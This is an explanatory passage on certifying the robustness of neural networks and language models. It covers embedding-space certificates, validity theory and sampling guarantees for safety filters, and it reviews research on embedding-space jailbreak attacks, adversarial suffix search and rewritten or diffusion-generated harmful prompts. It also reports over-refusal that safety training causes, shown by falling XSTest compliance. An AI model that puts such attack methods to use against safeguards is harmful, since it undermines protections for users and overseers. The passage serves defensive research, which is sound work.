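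Zhang, Huang and colleagues certified properties of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide how much each token draws on the others. One property was that a head always gives the most weight to the same token. Two heads of BERT-tiny passed all the tests in balls of radius 0.002, so the certificates did not distinguish them. They then replaced each ball with a set spanning five paraphrases of a sentence. Over three such sets, the certified rate for this property was 43% to 57% for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. A perfect result on the balls therefore doesn't predict the result on paraphrases. The lower rates don't show that the heads treat the paraphrases differently, because the sets also include blends of the paraphrases, which aren't texts, and a certifier can fail to prove something true.

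*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measured the distances between words and misspellings with one letter missing, between synonyms, and between antonyms. The certified radius of its toy classifier, 0.0001 in ℓ∞, was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. According to the paper, such comparisons are rough because a misspelling changes one position, while the ball lets all positions change at once. The paper also used a simplified vocabulary of about 10,000 words.

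Some radii are large enough to reach other tokens. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to a model's weights and argues, in what it calls a heuristic analysis, that the resulting stability carries over to changes in the embeddings. Swapping several tokens then counts as a single change, measured in the ℓ2 norm, so four swaps of 0.5 each have a combined size of 1.0. A certified embedding radius doesn't correspond to a fixed number of edits, because the same radius may allow several swaps between close tokens but not even one between distant ones.

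A certificate for a ball that contains only one text still guarantees, for example, that rounding the vectors slightly won't change the answer. But it doesn't cover any other prompt, so a model could have such a certificate around one sentence and be wrong about every paraphrase of it.

### Synonyms and opposites in one ball

A larger radius can make the ball invalid because the ball may then include a word's opposite. Models learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites often occur in the same contexts. For example, people write "the food was good" and "the food was bad" in otherwise similar reviews.

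Suppose that "great" lies at a distance of 0.9 from "good", and "bad" at 0.8. A ball of radius 0.7 around "the food was good" contains neither alternative. Any ball large enough to include "great" also includes "bad", so a certificate for it proves that the classifier gives a good review and a bad one the same label. Similarly, any ball around the grey image that included the shifted edge also included the erased speck.

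### The embedding gap

Representing a whole sentence as a single vector avoids the problem of length, because every sentence has the same number of coordinates. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied certificates for such sentence embeddings. One task was to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, such as "Are you a robot?", which some proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other was to recognise medical questions. An existing language model turned each sentence into a vector, and a small two-layer classifier labelled the vector.

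Some researchers use the term "embedding gap" for the fact that most vectors in an embedding space don't correspond to any sentence. The term also covers cases in which the embedding model places sentences with different meanings close together.

To measure the gap, Casadio and colleagues drew an ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube, around each sentence of the class they wanted to recognise. They recorded how many cubes a verifier could prove and how many altered versions of the sentences fell inside any cube. The alterations included typing errors, missing words and changed word order. For the medical questions, they also included rewordings by a language model. For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced each cube with the smallest box around a sentence and several altered versions of it, after rotating the axes for a closer fit.

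| Certified set | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The verifier was most successful with the smallest cubes. For the medical questions, however, those cubes contained 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. The larger cubes contained far more, but the verifier could prove few or none of those cubes. The columns for altered sentences include sentences in every cube or box, proved or not, so the useful coverage of the larger sets is much lower than these figures suggest.

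The boxes are a better compromise, especially for medical questions. After training the classifier on the boxes and switching to a more exact verifier, Casadio and colleagues verified 45.1% of the boxes for robot questions and 82.2% for medical ones. Some of the altered sentences in the test were of the same kinds as those used to draw the boxes, so the boxes may cover fewer of the rewordings real users come up with.

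A box can also contain sentences that should have a different label. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", a language model wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the new sentence's vector is inside a proved box, the classifier provably gives it the wrong label. Two people checked a sample of the altered sentences. For robot questions rephrased by a language model, one judged that the label was still right in 78% of cases and the other in 70%. Over the whole sample, they often disagreed about which labels were still right.

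Casadio and colleagues also looked for sentences of the other class inside proved boxes. In the worst case, they found some in three of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09%. One was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?" They found none for medical questions. They conclude that the problem exists but isn't severe. The 0.09% understates the rate among proved boxes, because the 3,400 includes boxes that weren't proved. The verifier had proved 21.89% of them, or about 744, so the rate among those was about 0.4%. The researchers also tested only altered versions of sentences they already had, and a deliberate search might find sentences of the other class in more boxes.

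The proofs cover only the small classifier. The embedding model that supplies its input can move a sentence's vector a long way when one word changes, and the certificate does not limit that movement. Casadio and colleagues propose using the verified classifier as a filter to catch sensitive questions before they reach a large language model. They chose a small classifier because the best verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while current language models have billions.

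### Attacks on the vectors themselves

An embedding-space attack searches for harmful changes directly to embedding vectors, without requiring that the changed vectors match any text. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used such attacks to test the safety training of openly available models. They left the models' weights unchanged and did not limit the size of the vectors they added, because they wanted to find the worst output a model could be made to produce.

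The main tests covered four models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. For each model, the attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of the harmful instructions, counting success at any point during the search. Schwinn and colleagues identified success partly by the absence of standard refusal phrases, a method that can count useless answers as successes. Vectors found with one set of instructions often worked on others. The attacks needed less computation than retraining a model to remove its safety behaviour, and they recovered information that developers had tried to make models forget.

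An embedding-space attack requires access to the model's internals. People who download open weights have that access, but users of a hosted chatbot normally don't, because they send text and the service looks up the vectors. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, so even complete resistance to these attacks wouldn't make an open model safe from misuse.

To use a harmful vector against a hosted chatbot, an attacker would have to find tokens that have the same effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found that replacing the vector with the nearest real token often removes the effect, because the token is too far from the vector.

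A certificate whose ball contains only one text has little security value. Attackers who can insert vectors have no reason to stay within the radius, and attackers who can only send text can't reach anything in the ball except the original prompt.

### Training against embedding-space attacks

Embedding-space attacks are more useful to developers, who have the weights of their own models. Adversarial training needs a new attack for every training example, and searching for harmful text is slow. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add a 20-token suffix to a prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), by Xhonneux and colleagues, replaced this search with projected gradient descent inside a ball around each token's vector. This method is called continuous adversarial training.

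Each safety example consists of a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer y and a refusal s. The attack looks for the change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, while moving no token's vector by more than ε. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

α · log [ p(y | E(x) + δ) / p(s | E(x) + δ) ] − log p(a | q).

The first term falls when the refusal becomes more likely than the harmful answer under attack. The second term falls when the model becomes more likely to give a normal answer a to an ordinary question q, so including it discourages the model from refusing everything. The number α sets the balance between them.

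The method helps against attacks that use real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied it to six models with ε = 0.05 and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded before and after training. One attack searches for a harmful suffix, and the other uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The last column shows how often, on ordinary questions, another model preferred the trained model's answers over those of an older reference model.

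| Model | Suffix search | Rewriting | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

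Both attacks became less successful against every model but still sometimes worked, and every model's ordinary answers got worse. Mistral-7B's answers got so much worse that few people would want to use the modified model.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, report a similar benefit with less harm to ordinary answers. On Zephyr-7B, continuous adversarial training reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 85.6% to 5.0%, and the model still complied with 97.5% of a small set of harmless requests. Their own method, which gives more weight to the training examples on which the attack does best, lowered the average to 3.9%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of it stopped every attack, but the model then handled only 65% of the harmless requests properly. They used 40 harmful requests, so each one accounts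 for 2.5 percentage points of any single attack's success rate.

### A theory for linear transformers

It isn't obvious why training a model on vectors that no text produces should help it resist attacks written as text. Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a much simpler system, a linear transformer that learns to solve regression problems.

In their model, a prompt consists of N solved examples, each a list of numbers with its answer, followed by a new list whose answer the transformer must predict. A matrix W turns each list into an embedding. During training, an attacker may move each example's embedding by up to ε. In the later test, the attacker instead changes the original numbers of the last M examples, each by up to ρ. The theorem bounds the expected error under this second attack by a constant multiple of

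(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴),

plus another constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of W after training, which measure how much W stretches its inputs in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest of them.

With two singular values of 1, the fraction is 2 when ε is 0, 1 when ε is 1, and about 0.12 when ε is 2. So training with a larger radius in the embedding space lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the original input. Fu and Wang take this to explain why the method works.

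The theorem supports this less strongly than it may seem to. It gives an upper bound, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the added constant doesn't shrink as ε grows. The singular values come from the trained matrix and may also change with ε. If training with twice the radius doubled them all, the fraction would stay the same. The radius matters only relative to the scale of the embeddings, which is also why one can't compare certified radii from different language models.

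The setting is also far from a chatbot, since the proof assumes linear attention, normally distributed data, special starting weights and a simplified training objective. The test attack changes the input values gradually, while an attacker who swaps tokens has to jump from one token to another. The theorem therefore connects two kinds of continuous change, and extending it to actual text relies on analogy.

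Fu and Wang tested one implication of the theorem, that very large and very small singular values should both be harmful. They added a penalty for uneven singular values to the training objective. For Vicuna-7B, the share of preferred answers rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while attacks became slightly more successful. But they also reduced α from 0.5 to 0.1 in the new method, which puts less weight on the safety examples and could by itself explain the improvement in ordinary answers. Changing the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which also doesn't support the theory.

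### Rewordings that still get through

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that continuous adversarial training is only a partial solution. It makes a model robust around the prompts in its training set, but a small set of prompts represents natural language poorly. They cite earlier findings that people can get around a model's safety training by putting a request in the past tense or translating it.

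The experiments used an infinite radius ε and limited the attack only by its number of steps, mainly to have fewer settings to tune. Every prompt with the right number of tokens is inside such a ball, but training visits only the few points the search reaches. Training with an infinite radius therefore provides no robustness guarantee over the infinite ball.

To test the models on more natural prompts, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position. Given a harmful answer, it generates prompts likely to lead to that answer. Such prompts often work on several models, whereas the output of a suffix search tends to work only on the model it was designed for. Their training method, DAT, applies the embedding-space attack to these generated prompts. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 100 harmful requests. The last column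 shows the share of requests that a model complied with on XSTest, which checks for excessive refusals.

| Model and training | Suffix search | Many random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack tested | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous training | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
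| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Continuous training | 9% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| DAT | 5% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

Continuous training stopped nearly all the suffix attacks on both models but hardly any of the diffusion-written prompts. Training on diffusion-written prompts alone had roughly the reverse effect, since random variations still broke the model 88% of the time. The combination did much better, although part of its advantage comes from training on the same kind of prompts that the strongest attack uses. The main tests don't include past-tense or translated prompts as separate attacks, so they don't show how far DAT fixes those weaknesses.

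Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also prove that the average loss on diffusion-written prompts is close to the average loss on real prompts if the two distributions are close. If the absolute value of the loss is at most M and the total variation distance between the distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at most η, the averages differ by at most 2Mη. With M = 1 and η = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. Applying the theorem requires knowing η for the prompts people actually write, and some prompts could still succeed even if the average loss is low.

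### Safe answers instead of constant ones

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues point out that safety training for language models aims for harmless output whatever the prompt, rather than for a constant label. They treat prompts mainly as triggers and don't require a changed prompt to keep the original's meaning.

This changes the fifth premise, that a good model would give the same output across the whole ball. The property to prove is now

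F(x′) is harmless for every x′ in the certified set,

and the second premise, that every input in the ball has the same true label, is no longer needed. A ball that contains both "How do I commit fraud?" and "How do I report fraud?" causes no difficulty here, because a model can refuse the first question, answer the second, and be harmless both times. Synonyms, opposites and vectors without any text can all belong to the set. Validity therefore no longer puts an upper limit on the radius. This is why an infinite radius can make sense in safety training, although it would be absurd for an image classifier.

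A model that refuses everything is harmless, so harmlessness alone is a low standard. The training objective is also stricter than harmlessness, because it rewards refusal at every vector the attack finds. Some of those vectors may resemble harmless questions, which would teach the model to refuse where it should answer. That would be an invariance failure, and it is consistent with the fall in XSTest compliance from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama-3-8B. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model still answers harmless requests.

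The argument also assumes that one can judge an answer without knowing the question. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues define harmfulness as a property of the answer alone. This works for detailed instructions on how to commit a crime, but not for "Yes, that's safe", which is a good answer if the question is about taking a painkiller with water and may be a dangerous one if it is about taking it with wine. For advice of this kind, a change in the prompt's meaning changes which answers are acceptable, so the argument again depends on the second premise.

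Where harmfulness does depend only on the answer, the main question is whether a proof covers the prompts that people will send. A proof of harmless output over all lists of vectors up to the model's maximum length would cover every possible prompt, but no current method comes close to producing one, and the property might not hold for a useful model. A proof over a smaller set might leave out prompts that people will send. In further tests on Llama-3-8B, raising the number of diffusion-written training prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%. At equal rates of compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of these attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39%.

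## Evidence that would support the larger claim

A certifier doesn't check the five premises, so developers need other evidence before they can use a certificate to support a claim about meaning. Psychologists face a similar problem when they infer a person's ability from a test score, and much of their theory also applies to certificates.

### What validity theory adds

Validity has a broader meaning in psychology than it does for a certified ball of inputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that a test is not valid in itself, because evidence and theory can only support a particular interpretation and use of its scores. A certified radius likewise has to be judged together with the claim it is used to support.

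The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to the interpretation of test scores. A test can leave out part of the ability, as a certificate does when its ball excludes tilted photographs. Scores can also depend on something other than the ability, sometimes in a way that helps people who lack it. A classifier that relies on an overly robust feature, such as the number of bright pixels in a digit, gets high certified accuracy this way.

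Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, described validation as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, to the real world and finally to a decision. For a certificate, proofs about individual test inputs secure only the start of a chain that continues to certified accuracy, to other inputs from the same source, to inputs encountered in use, and finally to the decision to deploy the model.

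*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that AI evaluation has paid limited attention to these questions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that developers must demonstrate validity for the specific claim and use, and can't infer it from predictive performance alone. For the claim that a model responds to meaning, the evidence could look like this:

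| Premise | Evidence to collect | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct centre | Experts label a random sample of certified inputs without seeing the model's answers | The experts disagree with the model |
| Valid ball | People relabel the most misleading inputs that a search can find in the ball | People reliably give one of them a new label |
| Coverage | Developers list the changes they expect in use and test or certify each one | The model fails under a listed change, or users meet an unlisted one |
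| Representative inputs | Developers draw random samples from actual use and repeat this over time | Results on a new sample are clearly worse |
| Constancy is wanted | Experts define the right output across the set and supply pairs of inputs with different answers | A good output would vary within the set, or the model misses the difference between paired inputs |

### Searching for the worst image

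Random samples from a ball are poor evidence that every input in it has the same meaning. In the grey image with 1,024 pixels, erasing the speck takes a change of 1.0 in one particular direction. A random change of size 1.163 spreads over all 1,024 directions, so it typically moves the image only 1.163/√1,024, or about 0.036, along that one. A person looking at a million random images from the ball would see the speck in every one, although the ball also contains the image without it.

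The search therefore has to look for edits that change what people see, made either by hand or with a robust network as a guide. The raters should also see unaltered images, and they shouldn't know the original labels.

If a search finds no images that people relabel, researchers can test the search by repeating it at a larger radius where they know labels can change. If it finds none there either, then finding none at the smaller radius is weak evidence that none exist.

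An easier check is based on the theorem by Mangal and colleagues that relates certified accuracy to accuracy under attack. The theorem requires any two natural inputs with different true labels to be at least twice the radius apart. Developers can measure the distances between labelled examples, and one pair that is too close refutes the condition. But a dataset may not contain the same scan with and without a speck, so passing this check doesn't show that the balls are valid.

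### A written list of changes

Before developers can judge coverage, they have to write down what they want to cover. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) defines a network's domain as the inputs it is intended for, and requires developers to describe that domain using clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, these might include a face at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of it visible.

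The standard gives examples of how two scans of the same patient can differ: the patient has moved slightly, the light has changed, an object is reflected, or later processing has added noise. A list of expected changes for a medical classifier could start with these four. A norm ball might cover the noise, and a certificate for rotations could cover part of the patient's movement. The developers may have to test reflections by photographing real ones and counting the classifier's errors.

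According to ISO/IEC, a stability result must also specify the inputs and outputs it covers, and it relies on prior information about the expected output. Guarantees over all possible inputs, not just those around one test input, are more practical when each input number has a meaning, because engineers can then state its valid range. A system that prevents aircraft collisions is one example.

The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which outputs vary when inputs change, and treats it separately from stability. A note in the published edition describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes, which contradicts the definition and is probably a drafting error. In ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, sensitivity meant responding when a change is informative.

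For text, the list might include typing errors and changes of layout. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive certificates for random changes of this kind. They found that such changes can shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction as well as scatter them. Their bound adds the largest average shift to an allowance for the scatter, and subtracting a correction from the outputs can reduce that shift. The guarantee holds with a stated probability for random changes, so it doesn't cover a typing error that an attacker has chosen.

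### Inputs from actual use

A guarantee can fail badly when the inputs change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only if their stated confidence is above a threshold. The researchers set thresholds on ARC, a collection of school science questions, with a target of at most 20% wrong answers, then used the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the target, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 95.9% of the questions and got almost half of those wrong.

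*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the errors of models that check other models' answers. It lists what has to stay fixed between certification and use, including the weights of the model that writes the answers, its method of choosing words, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts. If a change in any of these alters the certified distribution, developers have to compute the guarantee again.

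Drawing the sample from real traffic avoids much of this problem if every input has a known chance of being selected. Sampling only the inputs that users complained about would overstate the error rate, and sampling only from the first quiet week after launch might understate it. Developers also have to repeat the sampling, because the way people use a model changes.

### Changes that should alter the answer

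Developers also need to test pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as a scan with and without a lesion, because a model that ignores its inputs would pass every test that makes only harmless changes.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) similarly tests whether a text's embedding moves further under edits that change the meaning than under edits that preserve it. The embedding did so for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short, deliberately difficult questions. For the remaining short questions, a ball wide enough to include the edits that preserve meaning would also include some that change it. The result comes from a company's own pilot study on one dataset, and it depends on sorting the edits correctly.

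### Independent judges: the study by Yang and Zhou

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) shows how to test a claim about meaning without relying on the model the claim is about. It studies attacks on image encoders such as CLIP. These attacks alter a picture to directly maximise the similarity between its embedding and that of a caption, such as "teapot". An increase in similarity is therefore expected, yet attackers often cite it as evidence that the picture now carries the caption's meaning.

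They separate five levels of evidence, and success at one level doesn't imply success at the next:

| Level | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | The attacker has chosen a concept, such as "teapot" | Whether the picture has changed at all |
| Alignment | The attacked encoder gives a higher similarity score | Whether another model recognises a teapot |
| Independent recovery | Separately trained classifiers find signs of a teapot | Whether people see one |
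| Downstream effects | Captions, answers or search results change | Whether people see one |
| Human judgment | People report a teapot in a study planned in advance | Whether everyone would see one |

The experiments cover alignment and independent recovery. The main judge was a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, whose design and training differ from those of the encoders. For each class a, the judge's score z_a gives a margin over the other classes:

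m_a = z_a − log(mean of exp(z_c) over all other classes c).

Yang and Zhou measured how much the attack raised the target's margin, then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen other classes. If the margin for "teapot" rises by 4 and the others rise by 1 on average, the evidence score is 3. The subtraction removes changes that would have favoured almost any class.

They also tested whether the judge could detect a target that was present. They blended photographs with real pictures of the target class, in proportions from 25% to 100%, and the score rose with each step. Before the main experiment, they fixed a reference level of 5.37, based on the 50% blend.

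The main experiments compared ordinary CLIP, four adversarially trained versions of it, and SigLIP, a similar encoder with a different training objective. The table shows results for 300 attacked images per encoder at each size of change. The last two columns are for the largest changes, and "recognised" means the judge ranked the target among its five most likely classes.

| Encoder | Evidence at 4/255 | Evidence at 16/255 | Evidence at 64/255 | Alignment | Recognised |
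|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.3% |
| FARE (robust) | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 0.38 | 18.0% |
| TRADES (robust) | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 0.32 | 21.3% |
| PMG (robust) | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 0.32 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA (robust) | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 0.32 | 26.7% |

Ordinary CLIP had the highest alignment but very little independent evidence. Among images attacked through the same robust encoder, those that gained more alignment also tended to gain more evidence, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.00. Yang and Zhou predicted that encoders with higher average alignment would produce less evidence, but they found no relation across the six encoders. An alignment score can therefore help compare images attacked through the same robust encoder, but it can't show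 which of two encoders produced more convincing images.

A stronger attack, 100 steps of projected gradient descent, didn't help. On exploratory data, it raised CLIP's alignment from 0.49 to 0.63, but the evidence score fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

No encoder reached the reference level of 5.37, set by the 50% blend, at any size of change. The highest average was 5.24, for TeCoA in an earlier round. When Yang and Zhou measured the 50% blend again on other images, they got 4.65, so they call the three results between 4.65 and 5.37 inconclusive. They also don't claim that the reference level marks the point where a picture becomes convincing or useful to an attacker.

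At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, none of the attacks moved the judge far towards the target. This is mild evidence for the validity of balls of that size, since it suggests that such small changes seldom create a new object. The evidence is only mild because the judge is another neural network and no people took part. A second judge broadly agreed at the larger sizes, but it belonged to the same family of architectures as the encoders, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that indicators can agree because they share a bias. The encoders were existing models that differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that robust training caused the difference in their results.

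Yang and Zhou recommend that researchers making claims about meaning restrict alignment scores to the encoder tested, add an independent judge with positive and negative controls, and compare the attack with stronger ones. Researchers should also test robust encoders on changes of the size used in training and on slightly larger ones. A study of certified models could use the same design, with people as the final judges.

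### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

Proofs that cover every input in a set don't yet scale to large language models. An alternative is to define a distribution of prompts, draw a random sample and bound the model's failure rate on the whole distribution. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a range for that rate calculated from the number of failures in independent trials.

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee for prompts that differ only in, for example, whether they mention a man or a woman. They put the same random prefix before each version and used a bias detector to compare the answers. To address the premise that the answer should stay the same, they left out questions for which different answers are appropriate, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. They say their guarantee is about average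 behaviour, because the prefixes are not provably the worst ones.

Prompts can also be generated so that the correct answer is already known. In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) generate questions from a database of linked facts, then add distracting passages and replace names with synonyms. The database supplies the answers, so nobody has to label each prompt.

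*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. One test used a driving simulator to generate 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers from two small vision-language models.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
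| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the car stop here? | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Must the car stop here? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |

A guarantee for clear weather evidently doesn't extend to rain, and rain can change the result in either direction. The correct answer to the turning question was always yes, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The braking question is better evidence of understanding, because only some scenes contained a barrier.

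Developers can combine sampling with proofs. *BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds on a model's behaviour for each of 300 sampled prompts, then uses them to draw a conclusion about the distribution the prompts came from. In a test of privacy attacks, at least 42% of prompts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. Certified accuracy can support a similar conclusion if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model receives in use.

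### 300 paraphrases without a failure

Suppose a safety filter should block a certain harmful request however somebody phrases it. A tester draws 300 paraphrases at random from those a language model would write, and the filter blocks them all. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the filter fails on fewer than 1% of such paraphrases. The two-sided interval that Chaudhary and her co-authors use would give a limit of 1.2%. With one failure among the 300, the one-sided limit would be about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 paraphrases without a failure.

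The result applies only to paraphrases from the source tested. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests safety filters by asking a language model to rephrase a text while keeping its meaning and tone, and then removes unsuitable versions. Real users may write in slang or another language, and the removal step may discard the paraphrases that the safety filter would be most likely to misclassify.

The trials must also be independent. Thirty paraphrases of each of ten requests don't count as 300 independent tests of the filter in general, because the filter may fail on nearly every version of one request. For a general claim, the tester should draw 300 requests and one paraphrase of each. The limit also rises, from 1% to about 1.2%, if the judge overlooks a fifth of all failures at random.

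This result does not limit the worst case. A filter could fail on 0.9% of paraphrases and still produce it, and an attacker who tried 500 random paraphrases would then have a 99% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who searched systematically might need far fewer.

### From the model to the whole system

How often a vision model errs does not determine whether the car or aircraft that uses it is safe. There is little evidence on how a model's robustness affects the whole system. Mangal and colleagues infer from work on vision-based control systems by Calinescu and colleagues (2022) and Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) that making a vision model more robust can directly improve the system's safety.

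However, the 2022 study found a link between robustness and accuracy across different inputs to the same model. Robust training produces a different model, which is often less accurate on ordinary images. The link better supports the use suggested earlier, in which a car slows down when certification fails.

In an invented example, a car's detector misses 1% of obstacles in images with a certificate and 10% in images without one, and 80% of images with obstacles have a certificate. If the car always drives at full speed, it misses 2.8% of obstacles at that speed. If it slows down whenever certification fails, that figure falls to 0.8%, but the car often drives slowly. To make a safety claim, engineers would also need to know how often misses persist over several consecutive images, since one missed image may do no harm but a full second of misses could cause a crash.

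### A model certificate statement

Developers could publish all this evidence with the certified radius. Koomullil proposes a similar "assurance card" for each language model answer, listing its scope, its evidence and how recent the checks are. The statement below uses invented figures for a fictional factory whose classifier checks welded joints for cracks.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model and task | Version 3.1 labels greyscale photographs of 224 by 224 pixels as "cracked" or "intact". |
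| Certified set | All images within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of the photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each smoothing proof holds with 99.9% confidence. |
| Result | Of 1,000 photographs, the model was right and certified on 870, or 87% (95% interval 85% to 89%). It was wrong but certified on 25. |
| Correct centres | Two inspectors labelled every photograph without seeing the model's answers. X-rays settled disagreements. |
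| Validity | Editors, guided by a robust network, searched 300 of the 870 balls for misleading images. Three inspectors relabelled what they found, mixed with unaltered photographs. In four balls, most inspectors changed their answer. With 95% confidence, this search would invalidate fewer than about 3% of such balls. |
| Coverage | Brightness ±20%: right and certified on 84%. Rotation ±5°: right and certified on 79%. Dirty lens: no certificate, nine errors in 300 photographs. Combinations of these changes: not tested. |
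| Response to meaning | Inspectors photographed 200 intact joints before and after a bending test cracked them. The model was right both times for 188. |
| Representativeness | The 1,000 photographs are a random sample from all production lines in September. Inspectors label 200 new ones each month. |
| Limits | The ball can be invalid for very faint cracks. Painting over 100 pixels that differ from the metal by 0.05 is a change of exactly 0.5. The statement doesn't cover larger tampering or other factories. |
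| Expiry | The statement lapses when the model, the camera or the type of steel changes. |

With this evidence, the factory could say that for about 87% of photographs like those from September, its classifier gives the right answer and no pixel change of up to 0.5 can alter it. It could also say that the classifier is usually still right after the listed changes in light, angle and lens, and usually detects when a joint cracks. The evidence would not show that the classifier detects every crack an inspector would.
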